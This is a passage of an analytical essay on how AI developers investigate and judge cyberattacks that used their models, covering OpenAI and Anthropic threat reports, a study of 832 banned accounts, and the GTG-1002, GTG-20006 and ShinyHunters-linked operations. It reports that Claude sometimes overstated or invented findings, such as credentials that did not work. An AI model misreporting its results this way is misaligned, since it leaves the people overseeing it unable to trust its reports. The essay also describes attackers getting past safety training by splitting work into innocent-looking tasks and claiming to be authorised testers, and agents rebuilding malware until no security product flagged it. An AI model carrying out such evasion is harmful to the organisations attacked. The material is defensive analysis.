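OpenAI works in much the same way. Its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a case in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Its larger reports usually describe a case under four headings: the actor, their behaviour, the completions (what the model produced) and the impact. Google's investigators can start from an account on Google's own models, but also from a victim's network or an attacker's server, because Google owns Mandiant, a firm that organisations call after a break-in.

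OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a "gray zone" of ambiguous requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. When the model refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests, the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code instead and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns in what a person does over time.

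To attribute an account, investigators need evidence that links it to activity elsewhere. In one of OpenAI's cases, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. The evidence was weaker for a group of Korean-language accounts. Their language, working hours and subjects fitted a campaign that the security company Trellix had tied to attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions, but OpenAI said it couldn't independently attribute the accounts to North Korea. It also found no evidence that its models had generated the malware used in that campaign. Even when investigators correctly link an account to a known group, they still have to establish what the model contributed to the group's attacks.

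Stolen credentials make attribution harder. An API key works like a password, so anyone who steals one can send requests in the customer's name. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who ran a campaign for a month using only stolen keys and mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. In such a case, investigators have to separate the attacker's requests from the owners' before they can say anything about the attacker.

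Attribution helps investigators judge a model's capability because it helps them estimate what the user could have done alone. A working intrusion tool in the account of a teenager with no programming experience suggests much more uplift than the same tool in the account of a state hacking team. Investigators used to infer some of the attacker's identity and skill from the quality of the attack. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind an operation, because it may have come from the model.

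### Four things to establish

An investigator has to establish four things before a case of misuse counts as good evidence that a model gave an attacker a dangerous capability. The developer's logs are enough to establish some of them.

| What has to be true | What the logs can show | What else may be needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model did the step | Every command, if the model worked as an agent; only the text, if it answered in a chat | The attacker's own files |
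| The step worked on a real target | The output that came back to the agent | The victim's records |
| The result depended on the model, beyond what the scaffold and operator contributed | Who made which decisions | A rerun with a different model |
| The attacker could not have done as well otherwise | Signs of the attacker's skill | A comparison with similar people who lack the model |

The model's actions are the easiest part of an attack to document. When an agent runs commands, the log usually contains each command, its result and the model's next decision. Investigators can also see how often a person stepped in. Chat logs provide much less evidence. In the Russian-speaking developer's case, OpenAI said that its models had not run any of the tools and that it couldn't verify what happened off its platform.

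An attacker may also divide the work among several models. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), the adversaries in OpenAI's cases typically planned with ChatGPT and used other models to carry out the plans. OpenAI would then have a record of the plan but not the attack. Attackers can also be wrong about which model they are using. Anthropic found a reseller that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model.

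It is harder to establish whether a step worked. If an agent receives a list of real customer records from a company's server, the log is strong evidence that it got in. But attackers also practise on their own machines, and a practice machine can look like a real target in a log. One group in Anthropic's report validated previously unknown software flaws in its own laboratory, which is evidence that the exploits worked there and weaker evidence that they would work against a defended network. The agent may also wrongly report success, so investigators should rely on the raw output rather than the agent's summary.

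Attackers' own accounts of their success are even weaker evidence. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* covers an October 2026 case in which the operators of a covert propaganda campaign used ChatGPT to write internal reports. OpenAI couldn't corroborate all their claims, and the operators had asked the model to find incidents they could falsely claim credit for. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that internal reports appeared to inflate the results with misleading calculations.

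*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a romance scam that appeared to be taking in thousands of dollars a day from hundreds of targets. Those figures came from what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify them.

Propaganda has to appear in public to have an effect, so investigators have something to measure. OpenAI grades influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far a campaign has spread. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives one campaign the lowest grade because it stayed on one platform and most of its posts drew little or no response. The Russian campaign of October reached the fifth category because politicians in several countries had probably commented on its material. A network intrusion may leave no public trace, so outsiders usually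 depend on the victim to confirm it.

### Was it the model?

An agent that breaks into a network relies on a scaffold, hacking tools and a person who chose the target. Some of these are now easy to get. Anthropic notes that public frameworks such as PentAGI reproduce much of the scaffolding that a suspected state group built for itself in 2025. To find out how much the model contributes, an investigator can rerun the task on a copy of the target, changing only the model. If an older model does just as well, the new one wasn't essential. If every model fails without a particular scaffold, the capability depends on the model and scaffold together.

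Real attacks almost never include such a comparison, but three researchers at the security company Hacktron came close to making one by accident. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that they were looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's community forum in late July 2026, hoping for a reward. With Claude Opus 4.8, they found flaws in the forum's software but failed to exploit them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that night, and the next day the team got into the ChatGPT accounts of some forum users.

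The new model is the obvious explanation because the people and the target were the same, but the team had also had a night's rest and learned from the failed attempts. Chance could have played a part too. If both models had a 50% chance of success on a single attempt, the first would fail and the second would succeed a quarter of the time. Ten independent attempts with each model would be much more informative. If one model succeeded five times and the other never did, the probability of all five successes coming from the same model by chance would be about 3%.

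Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, estimated that the hack would have taken him two to three months without AI. It took the team less than three days. That suggests AI made the work much faster, but the estimate is his own, and nobody timed a similar team without the model.

OpenAI usually judges whether attackers gained something new by asking what they could have found elsewhere. In the Russian-speaking developer's case, it found no evidence that its models had provided capabilities or directions that he couldn't have got from multiple public sources. This test is practical because an analyst can search for equivalent code or instructions. But it can miss uplift, because even when all the pieces are public, a person may be unable to combine them, fix the errors and adapt the result to a particular target without help.

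A refusal sometimes gives investigators a rough idea of what people can do without the model. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, from which OpenAI inferred that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. The operators evidently didn't need ChatGPT to launch the campaign, though they might have run it better or faster with its help.

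Doubts about uplift don't weaken the evidence of capability. If an agent completes a task for an expert, the agent can do that task, even if the expert could have done it herself.

### The 832 accounts

The largest public collection of such cases is a study by Guru and colleagues of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from a larger set of accounts banned in that period because their records were detailed enough to classify what the users had done. Anthropic had found the accounts through its automated safeguards and its threat intelligence team's investigations.

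For each account, the researchers summarised the activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attack methods. The catalogue separates tactics, an attacker's aims at each stage, from techniques, the ways of achieving them. For example, disguising a file is a technique for hiding from security software, which is a tactic. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The median account had used the model for 16 techniques.

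| What the user got the model to help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences in any way | 84.4% |
| Developing tools for an attack, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Weakening or disabling defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. Only 54 accounts used it for lateral movement, which generally requires existing access to a network. Guru and colleagues concluded that attackers relied on models much less once they had to adapt to a live environment. Still, 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, an agent that could have run commands for them.

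These percentages measure use, so an account whose malware never ran could get the same entry for tool development as one whose malware infected a hospital. The catalogue also has no entry for linking techniques autonomously, which set the highest-risk operation apart.

Anthropic's risk score for the accounts runs from 0 to 100 and combines the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the impact that investigators had observed or thought possible. Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack with one of these missing will fail. The researchers added their components so that an account with one missing or unclear element would still get attention. They give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a working exploit that can spread by itself. If that user scored 0 for threat and 90 out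 of 100 for each of the other two components, multiplying would give a risk of 0, while a simple average would give 60.

The score is therefore a tool for deciding whom to worry about. Guru and colleagues say it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It also combines several judgments, so a rise in the average score doesn't by itself show that the model has become more capable.

Technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score. After the researchers removed skill from the total, its correlation with the remaining components was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques was a similarly weak guide, with a correlation of 0.27. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. Accounts that engaged in it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. This result is partly circular,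 because the scoring gives lateral movement and similar activities the highest weights, which raises the score of any account that engages in them.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the year to 56.1% in the second. Searching a system for user accounts became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The researchers interpret this change in activity as a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk scores.

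### What caught accounts can't tell

Better detection could have contributed a lot. Let θ be the share of all malicious accounts that carry medium or higher risk, a the chance that one of these accounts ends up in the study, and b the same chance for a low-risk account. If q is the share of medium or higher risk within the study, then

q/(1 − q) = [θ/(1 − θ)] × (a/b).

The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% multiplies the left side by about 2.5. A 2.5-fold rise in a/b would produce the whole change even if the true mix of attackers stayed the same. Suppose 20% of malicious accounts were medium or higher risk throughout the year. Anthropic would have been twice as likely to include them as low-risk accounts at first, and five times as likely later. That is a big improvement for six months, so some of the increase probably reflects a real change in the mix of attackers. Nobody can say how much, because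 to calculate a and b, Anthropic would need to know how many malicious accounts it had missed.

The requirement for detailed records also affects which accounts are included. An agent that works through the night leaves thousands of commands to classify, far more than someone who asks three vague questions in a chat. The high share of Claude Code users may therefore reflect which accounts were easy to study as much as which tools attackers prefer. People who used other companies' models, ran open-weight models on their own computers or avoided detection are missing altogether.

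These problems matter less when the claim is only that a model can do something. One verified intrusion by a model shows that the model and its scaffold were capable of it, however unusual the case. But misuse by clumsy attackers, however many there are, cannot show that the model is incapable of more, because they may have asked it for very little. The 832 accounts are therefore better evidence of what attackers do with Claude than of the most it could do for them.

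### Did attackers gain anything new?

Developers have drawn very different conclusions from their investigations. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the post that introduced OpenAI's October report, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster, not gain novel offensive capability". OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Eleven months after the post, Anthropic said that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" and that AI had closed the gap in labour and tools between well-funded state operations and individuals.

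| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the cases | The previous quarter | December 2025 to August 2026 |
| Main use of the model in the cyber cases | Writing and fixing code and phishing messages | Carrying out or coordinating attacks as an agent |
| Measure of what attackers gained | Capabilities beyond what public sources offer | Speed, scale and depth |

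OpenAI's figure of 40 networks includes scams, propaganda and government surveillance projects, so it makes the evidence about hacking look broader than it is. The October report has three case studies of cyber operations, and in all of them the users mostly wanted help with code or phishing messages. OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable for those cases, but they provide little evidence about what an attacker could do with an agent, because the users used the model as an assistant.

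The dates explain some of the disagreement. Only a month after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which Claude had carried out much of the work, so the change can't have come entirely from improvements made in 2026. But Anthropic says the practice of having AI do much of the work had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. By then, anyone could also download scaffolds that a capable group once had to build.

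Models improved during the same period. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI rated its new security model "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. It had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber one level lower, at "High". The ratings measure what the models can do and don't show that criminals have used them this way, but they make it unsafe to apply OpenAI's October 2025 conclusion to its current models.

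The cyber cases behind Anthropic's conclusion all involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which were generally available, rather than its strongest models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, and says that their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks.

Different definitions probably explain more of the gap than different dates do. OpenAI asks whether the model gave attackers something they couldn't have found publicly, while Anthropic asks how much faster, more widely and more deeply it let them operate. A criminal who uses a familiar method to attack 200 companies in a weekend instead of two has gained a great deal by Anthropic's standard but nothing new by OpenAI's. OpenAI says that attackers moved faster, which Anthropic would count as uplift.

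Even so, some of Anthropic's cases appear to meet OpenAI's stricter standard. The hacktivist who used stolen keys worked with Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in website software, then used it against at least four real sites. Another group used autonomous workflows to search for unknown flaws in security products. If the model found those flaws, it provided something no public source could have. The published account is less clear about how much the operators contributed, particularly in the hacktivist's case.

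Some of Anthropic's own examples also don't fully support its claim about unsophisticated attackers. Two members of the group that searched for flaws were computer students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. A suspected Russian espionage team ran another operation. Because these people were hardly beginners, their cases are good evidence that a few skilled operators can now do work that would once have needed many, but much weaker evidence that someone with no skill can match them.

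The two companies' statements are therefore largely compatible. In late 2025, OpenAI saw people using a chatbot to speed up familiar work, and in 2026 Anthropic saw a selected group of attackers using agents to do much more of that work. It is unclear whether OpenAI would still reach the same conclusion.

OpenAI's later threat reports don't settle this. The February 2026 report covered scams, influence operations and an apparent attempt to target US officials and analysts. The June report covered propaganda, the July report covered scams, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), from August, covered propaganda again. OpenAI's *Security* page listed nine posts between 4 August and 30 September 2026, mostly about defensive products, critical cyber capabilities and incidents involving the company's own models. Judging by the titles, none was about outside hackers.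 In November the subject was distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

OpenAI may have published nothing because it found few intrusions, blocked them before they became notable, or passed them to the authorities instead. Its silence therefore doesn't show whether it still holds its 2025 conclusion.

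### Who chooses the cases

The cases in a threat report go through at least two rounds of selection. The developer first has to catch the attacker, and then decides whether the case is worth publishing. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. That is a sensible way to warn defenders, who need to hear about new methods early, but it means readers can't tell from the report how common such attacks are or whether the average attacker gains much.

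Developers can act against far more accounts than they could ever describe in case studies. OKdiario reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week for trying to copy its models. Copying models is a different problem from hacking, and one campaign may control many of these accounts, but the figure gives some idea of how much enforcement goes unpublished.

Companies also have an interest in how these cases look. A developer may want to show that its models are powerful, its safeguards work and its investigators are alert, but it may also want to avoid admitting that its product made a serious crime possible. OpenAI's finding that its models offered nothing novel and Anthropic's finding of no malicious cyber activity on its most powerful models are both reassuring about the companies' products. That doesn't make either finding wrong, but each comes from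 a company that sells the model, holds the logs and decides what to release.

Commercial rivalry also complicates attribution. In September 2026, OpenAI said that individuals associated with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI were behind parts of a distillation campaign against OpenAI's models. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that the company hadn't offered hard evidence for this. OpenAI may have good evidence that it can't publish without exposing private data or its detection methods, but readers still have to take the attribution on trust.

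Outsiders can check some of what a developer reports. Anthropic publishes technical traces from several cases, such as the attackers' internet addresses, which other organisations can search for in their own records. Microsoft independently described how the suspected Russian team stole data and delivered malware through hotel WiFi. Security companies had also documented activity that overlapped with OpenAI's cases. Such reports can confirm that an attack took place and sometimes who was behind it, but usually only the developer's logs record how much of the work the model did.

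## Cyber operations run largely by AI agents

Most of the people behind the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic studied used Claude to prepare attacks. But the company has also described operations in which agents carried out much of the intrusion. Four of these operations, two from 2025 and two from 2026, show how this use of agents developed.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described how attackers' use of AI changed in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. In March 2025, attackers were copying and pasting from a chatbot to build malware or phishing messages. After Claude Code came out, they used it to write scripts faster. In September, his team found a group that had automated most of the steps of an intrusion.

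### The 2025 extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a cybercriminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. Anthropic calls this attacker GTG-2002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for people it has seen misusing AI. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

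The attacker gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions with preferred methods of attack, a system for ranking victims and a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords inside victims' networks and altered the attack tools to get them past security software. It also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

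Anthropic doesn't estimate Claude's share of the work. It says Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into a network and which data to take. But in a later report, the company added that people remained closely involved in directing the operation, and that the intrusions began with remote-access systems that were already compromised. The campaign is therefore good evidence that Claude could do much of the work inside a network under supervision, but weaker evidence that it could have got in without help.

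The results are only partly confirmed. Anthropic says Claude extracted data from a defence contractor, a financial institution and several healthcare providers, but it doesn't say whether anyone paid. The report also includes a summary that ticks off objectives such as full administrative control. Anthropic labels this summary and the ransom notes as simulated, so they show the kind of text Claude produced but aren't records of a break-in.

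The only failures in the account are early attempts to evade security software, after which Claude supplied other techniques. Anthropic doesn't name the model running in Claude Code or say what led investigators to the attacker. Afterwards, it began building a classifier for this kind of activity and a second detection method, which suggests that its existing tools didn't recognise it reliably.

### GTG-1002

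Anthropic detected a more automated operation in mid-September 2025. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams.

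The group had built a scaffold around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the scaffold divided the attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. It tracked progress and used the results of one task to set the next. Claude accessed hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs, such as network scanners and password crackers.

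Dividing the work also helped the group get around Claude's safety training, because each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators claimed to work for cybersecurity companies that were testing defences. The deception lasted long enough for them to launch the campaign, but its sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims.

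| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the targets and started the scaffold |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Found flaws, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the attack |
| Moving through a network | Collected credentials and tested where they worked | Authorised their use |
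| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted records by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Wrote notes that let another operator take over | Used the notes to plan further work |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. The requests peaked at several operations per second, faster than anyone could type, which is convincing evidence of automation. But it is unclear what was counted to get the percentage.

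In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude works for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude spends two to six hours extracting a database, and the person spends five to 20 minutes on review. In both examples, the person accounts for about 1% to 14% of the total time. The person's share would be smaller if measured by actions instead of time. Someone who gave five approvals while Claude ran 5,000 commands would account for about 0.1% of the actions, even though withholding any of those approvals could have stopped the attack.

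The estimate also covers only running the attack. Klein told CyberScoop that building the scaffold was the hardest part of the system, and that people had to do it. People also reviewed Claude's findings before letting it move from reconnaissance to testing for weaknesses.

They had good reason to check, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Mistakes like these can build up over a long attack. If an attack has five steps, each relying on the last, and Claude's report on each has a hypothetical 90% chance of being right, all five will be right only 59% of the time. Anthropic doesn't publish the real error rate, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of the successful intrusions depended on a person catching an error.

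Anthropic confirmed a handful of successes among 30 targets, which is a modest result, although the true number may be higher. CyberScoop's article opens by describing the 30 organisations as breached, but Anthropic said only that the group had targeted them.

### What the critics said

Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 included no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as an attacker's internet addresses, that security companies usually publish with such reports. Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, complained that it offered no intelligence defenders could act on and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and detectable with existing tools. The Stack quoted a consultant known as Kostas T, who described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". In a BleepingComputer article that appears in the AI Incident Database, the researcher Daniel Card called it "marketing guff".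 BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information about the attacks and received no answer.

*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that, without indicators, organisations couldn't use the report to find out whether GTG-1002 had attacked them too. The article contrasts the report with a recent advisory on Chinese espionage from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators.

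Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That partly answers the practical complaint, since those organisations could check their own systems and perhaps warn their customers. But private sharing doesn't help anyone without such an agreement, or let the public test Anthropic's account. In September 2026, Anthropic published indicators for several newer operations, but these relate to other attackers and can't be used to verify what GTG-1002 did.

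Official attention hasn't supplied an independent check either. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue has an entry for the campaign that largely restates Anthropic's description, though it attributes the campaign more cautiously to an actor with a "likely China nexus". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which fits the details better than some of the headlines did. The committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the record of the December 2025 hearing, lists Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, among the witnesses. The hearing shows that the committee took the report seriously, but it was not an outside examination of the logs.

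Klein gave some of the evidence for the attribution to China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and its targets matched the likely interests of the Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence because they are easy to fake. Anthropic has kept some of its other evidence private.

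Tiffany Saade, a researcher on Cisco's AI defence team, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use Claude, a closely monitored American model, when it could have built something in-house. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen. It may also have chosen Claude because it worked better than the alternatives. Either way, the group's motive has little bearing on what Claude could do.

The objection about ordinary tools is accurate, and Anthropic says the same. But the use of such tools is limited evidence about Claude's capability, because running a scanner is easy. According to Anthropic, Claude also did the harder work of interpreting the results, deciding what to try next and writing code to exploit a flaw in a particular system.

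A bigger problem for claims about uplift is that ordinary tools might have done some of the same work. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done. They also didn't know how often people had stepped in or how reliable Claude's output was. Klein's informed estimate is that the work would have taken a team of about ten people, but nobody has compared the campaign with one run by a similar group using conventional automation. Easterly's other questions also remain unanswered.

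### GTG-20006

The evidence of data theft is much clearer for GTG-20006, the suspected Russian espionage team in Anthropic's September 2026 report. The team copied entire mailboxes from at least two manufacturers of drone components. It also took the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. It stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies from a North African government technology authority.

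Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the team had targeted, mostly government, military, diplomatic and defence-industry bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure covers planning and reconnaissance as well as live attacks.

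Agents did much of the routine work. They registered web domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Under the team's direction, AI also ran commands on victims' systems and moved through their networks. The operators mainly stepped in to edit the instruction files behind these workflows. Some jobs, such as renewing stolen access tokens, ran on a schedule without human involvement, but the operators still made each targeting decision. Anthropic puts the operation near the middle of its range of autonomy.

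The team also automated its response to malware detection. Agents monitored whether security products had started to recognise its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware, and the workflow was designed to repeat this until no product flagged it. In the 2025 extortion campaign, Claude had suggested new ways to evade detection after earlier ones failed, whereas GTG-20006 made that kind of help a routine part of its operation.

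When a security company learns to recognise an attacker's tool, the attacker normally has to spend time building another. Easy, automatic rebuilding reduces that advantage, particularly for products that rely on recognising known code. But Anthropic doesn't say how often the rebuilt malware escaped detection, how long a rebuild took or how often a person had to help. It says capable attackers can now outpace new detections "at least in theory". The evidence supports that qualified claim, but doesn't show that this team always stayed ahead.

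Unlike GTG-1002, GTG-20006 has outside corroboration. In July, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign that delivered malware and phishing pages through the WiFi networks of hotels and similar venues in several countries. It attributed the campaign to part of Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments identify with Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's September report linked GTG-20006 to the same methods, and its attribution is consistent with Microsoft's.

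Each company also saw something the other had not reported. Microsoft was still investigating how the attackers had got into the WiFi networks when it published its findings, but it suspected a shared service because many of the affected networks had similar equipment and management systems. Anthropic later reported that GTG-20006 had compromised at least three vendors that operate WiFi for hotels, which fits that suspicion.

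The two accounts aren't fully independent, though. Microsoft says the attackers used AI to support "a significant portion" of their operations, but it also thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so it may have learned some of this from them. Microsoft found only slight evidence of AI use in the malware itself. The consistent style and detailed comments in one program suggested that its author might have used AI to write it. Microsoft's work is therefore much better confirmation that the attacks happened than of how much of them agents carried out.

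Anthropic doesn't explain how it first found GTG-20006. It also doesn't say which of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models the attackers used in this operation or in the criminal one below.

### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

GTG-50014 covers several clusters of criminals who Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment. Each cluster seems to have had its own tools and methods, so there is no single figure for how much of the work agents did.

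In the most automated case, an affiliate broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which can let someone into an account without a password, from more than 40 organisations' cloud systems. This took about 34 hours, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work.

An ordinary script could match the speed, which comes to about one set of tokens a minute. The way the affiliates worked is better evidence of capability. They often gave an agent a broad goal, such as retrieving data from a group of targets, and left it to examine the systems, write scripts and keep trying until it succeeded. Anthropic says the operators often didn't understand the systems they were attacking. If so, the agents were doing more than running commands that an expert had prepared.

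In another case, an attacker stole data from thousands of organisations through a different software provider. According to Anthropic, Claude helped the attacker understand the provider's interfaces, create more powerful access tokens and build tools for exporting data in bulk. This attack reached far more organisations than the more automated one. Anthropic likewise notes that a person directed every step of several of the most serious compromises in the report.

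Only some of the other results are well documented. The attackers stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. At an airline, they accessed systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, but Anthropic doesn't say how many they copied. They also claimed they could control electric car charging in the homes of an energy company's customers, but this is unconfirmed.

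Most of the intrusions began with stolen credentials. One French-speaking operator ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. The search used an existing scanning program, so the amount it collected mostly reflects the scale of the automation. In another case, attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

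Most of the failures that Anthropic reports were human mistakes. For example, the French-speaking operator exposed the address of one of his own servers. Anthropic doesn't say how often the affiliates' agents invented results, as Claude had for GTG-1002. Other attackers in the same report had started to guard against this problem. GTG-10007 told its agents to provide evidence for their findings, and GTG-50029 had agents vet findings from different models. Such checks could replace some of the human review that GTG-1002 relied on, but there are no published figures on how well they worked.

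### Comparing the 2025 cases with Anthropic's tests

Developers publish pre-release test results in a document called a system card. Comparing a model's card with a later attack could show why the attack came as a surprise. The tests might have failed to bring out an ability the model already had. They might have measured the ability accurately while the developer underestimated what people would do with it. Or they might have included only short tasks and so never covered an operation lasting several days.

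This comparison is hard to make for the 2025 cases because Anthropic says the attackers used Claude Code, a tool that can run different models, but doesn't say which model they ran. The dates are only a rough guide. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, and Anthropic says it identified the extortion campaign in June. By the time it detected GTG-1002 in September, Claude Opus 4.1 was also available. The attackers could also have used an older model.

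The comparison depends on which model each attacker used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers both of the May models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and includes safety evaluations of agents that operate computers and write code. Opus 4 was generally more capable, and Anthropic released it under AI Safety Level 3, which has stricter safeguards than the Level 2 it applied to Sonnet 4. An attack with Opus 4 would therefore raise questions about different test results and a different release decision than an attack with Sonnet 4. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic published an addendum with a separate section on cyber evaluations. If either attacker used that model, Anthropic can't have overlooked hacking altogether, but its tests may have been too easy, too short or poor at drawing out the model's abilities.

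The record of the extortion campaign doesn't support any of the three explanations over the others. It omits the model's name and the number of networks Claude failed to enter, and it gives no way to separate Claude's contribution from the attacker's instructions and existing access. The classifier Anthropic began building afterwards suggests a weakness in its monitoring, which a developer can have even if its tests measured the model's abilities correctly.

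Anthropic wrote that it had expected the capabilities used in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign to keep developing, but that the speed at which they had done so at scale stood out. Earlier in 2025, according to CyberScoop, researchers at New York University had built a comparable framework that used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. The basic ability was therefore known before Anthropic found the campaign, which makes it more likely that Anthropic underestimated how soon attackers would use it than that Anthropic was unaware of it. This conclusion is tentative, because a company can predict a general trend correctly and still misjudge a particular model's abilities.

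It is harder to say whether the tests covered anything as long as the GTG-1002 operation. Claude kept track of some of the attacks in that operation over several days, with a purpose-built scaffold and people who reviewed its findings. A test in which the model works alone could underestimate what such a team can do, because nobody would catch the credentials the model invented. A test on an undefended practice network could also overestimate it. To settle the question, evaluators would need to run the same model in a similar scaffold for several days, with and without human review at the points where GTG-1002 used it. Anthropic hasn't named the model or published the scaffold, so outside researchers can't yet run that test.

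## Unknown software vulnerabilities found with AI

Outside researchers can't repeat the GTG-1002 operation, but anyone with a copy of a program can check a claim that a model has found a flaw in it. The most informative claims concern zero-days, flaws that the software's maker didn't know about. An n-day is a flaw that somebody has already disclosed. The maker has often issued a fix, but many systems still lack it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls n-days more dangerous than zero-days in some ways, because attackers can work out the flaw from the fix. A model can do the same, so finding an n-day is weaker evidence of what the model can find on its own.

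A zero-day is unusually good evidence of a model's capability. Other researchers can reproduce it by running the same input on the same version of the program. The software's maker can examine it and, if it is real, will usually fix it and give it a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. If nobody had written about the flaw before, the model can't simply have recalled it from its training data.

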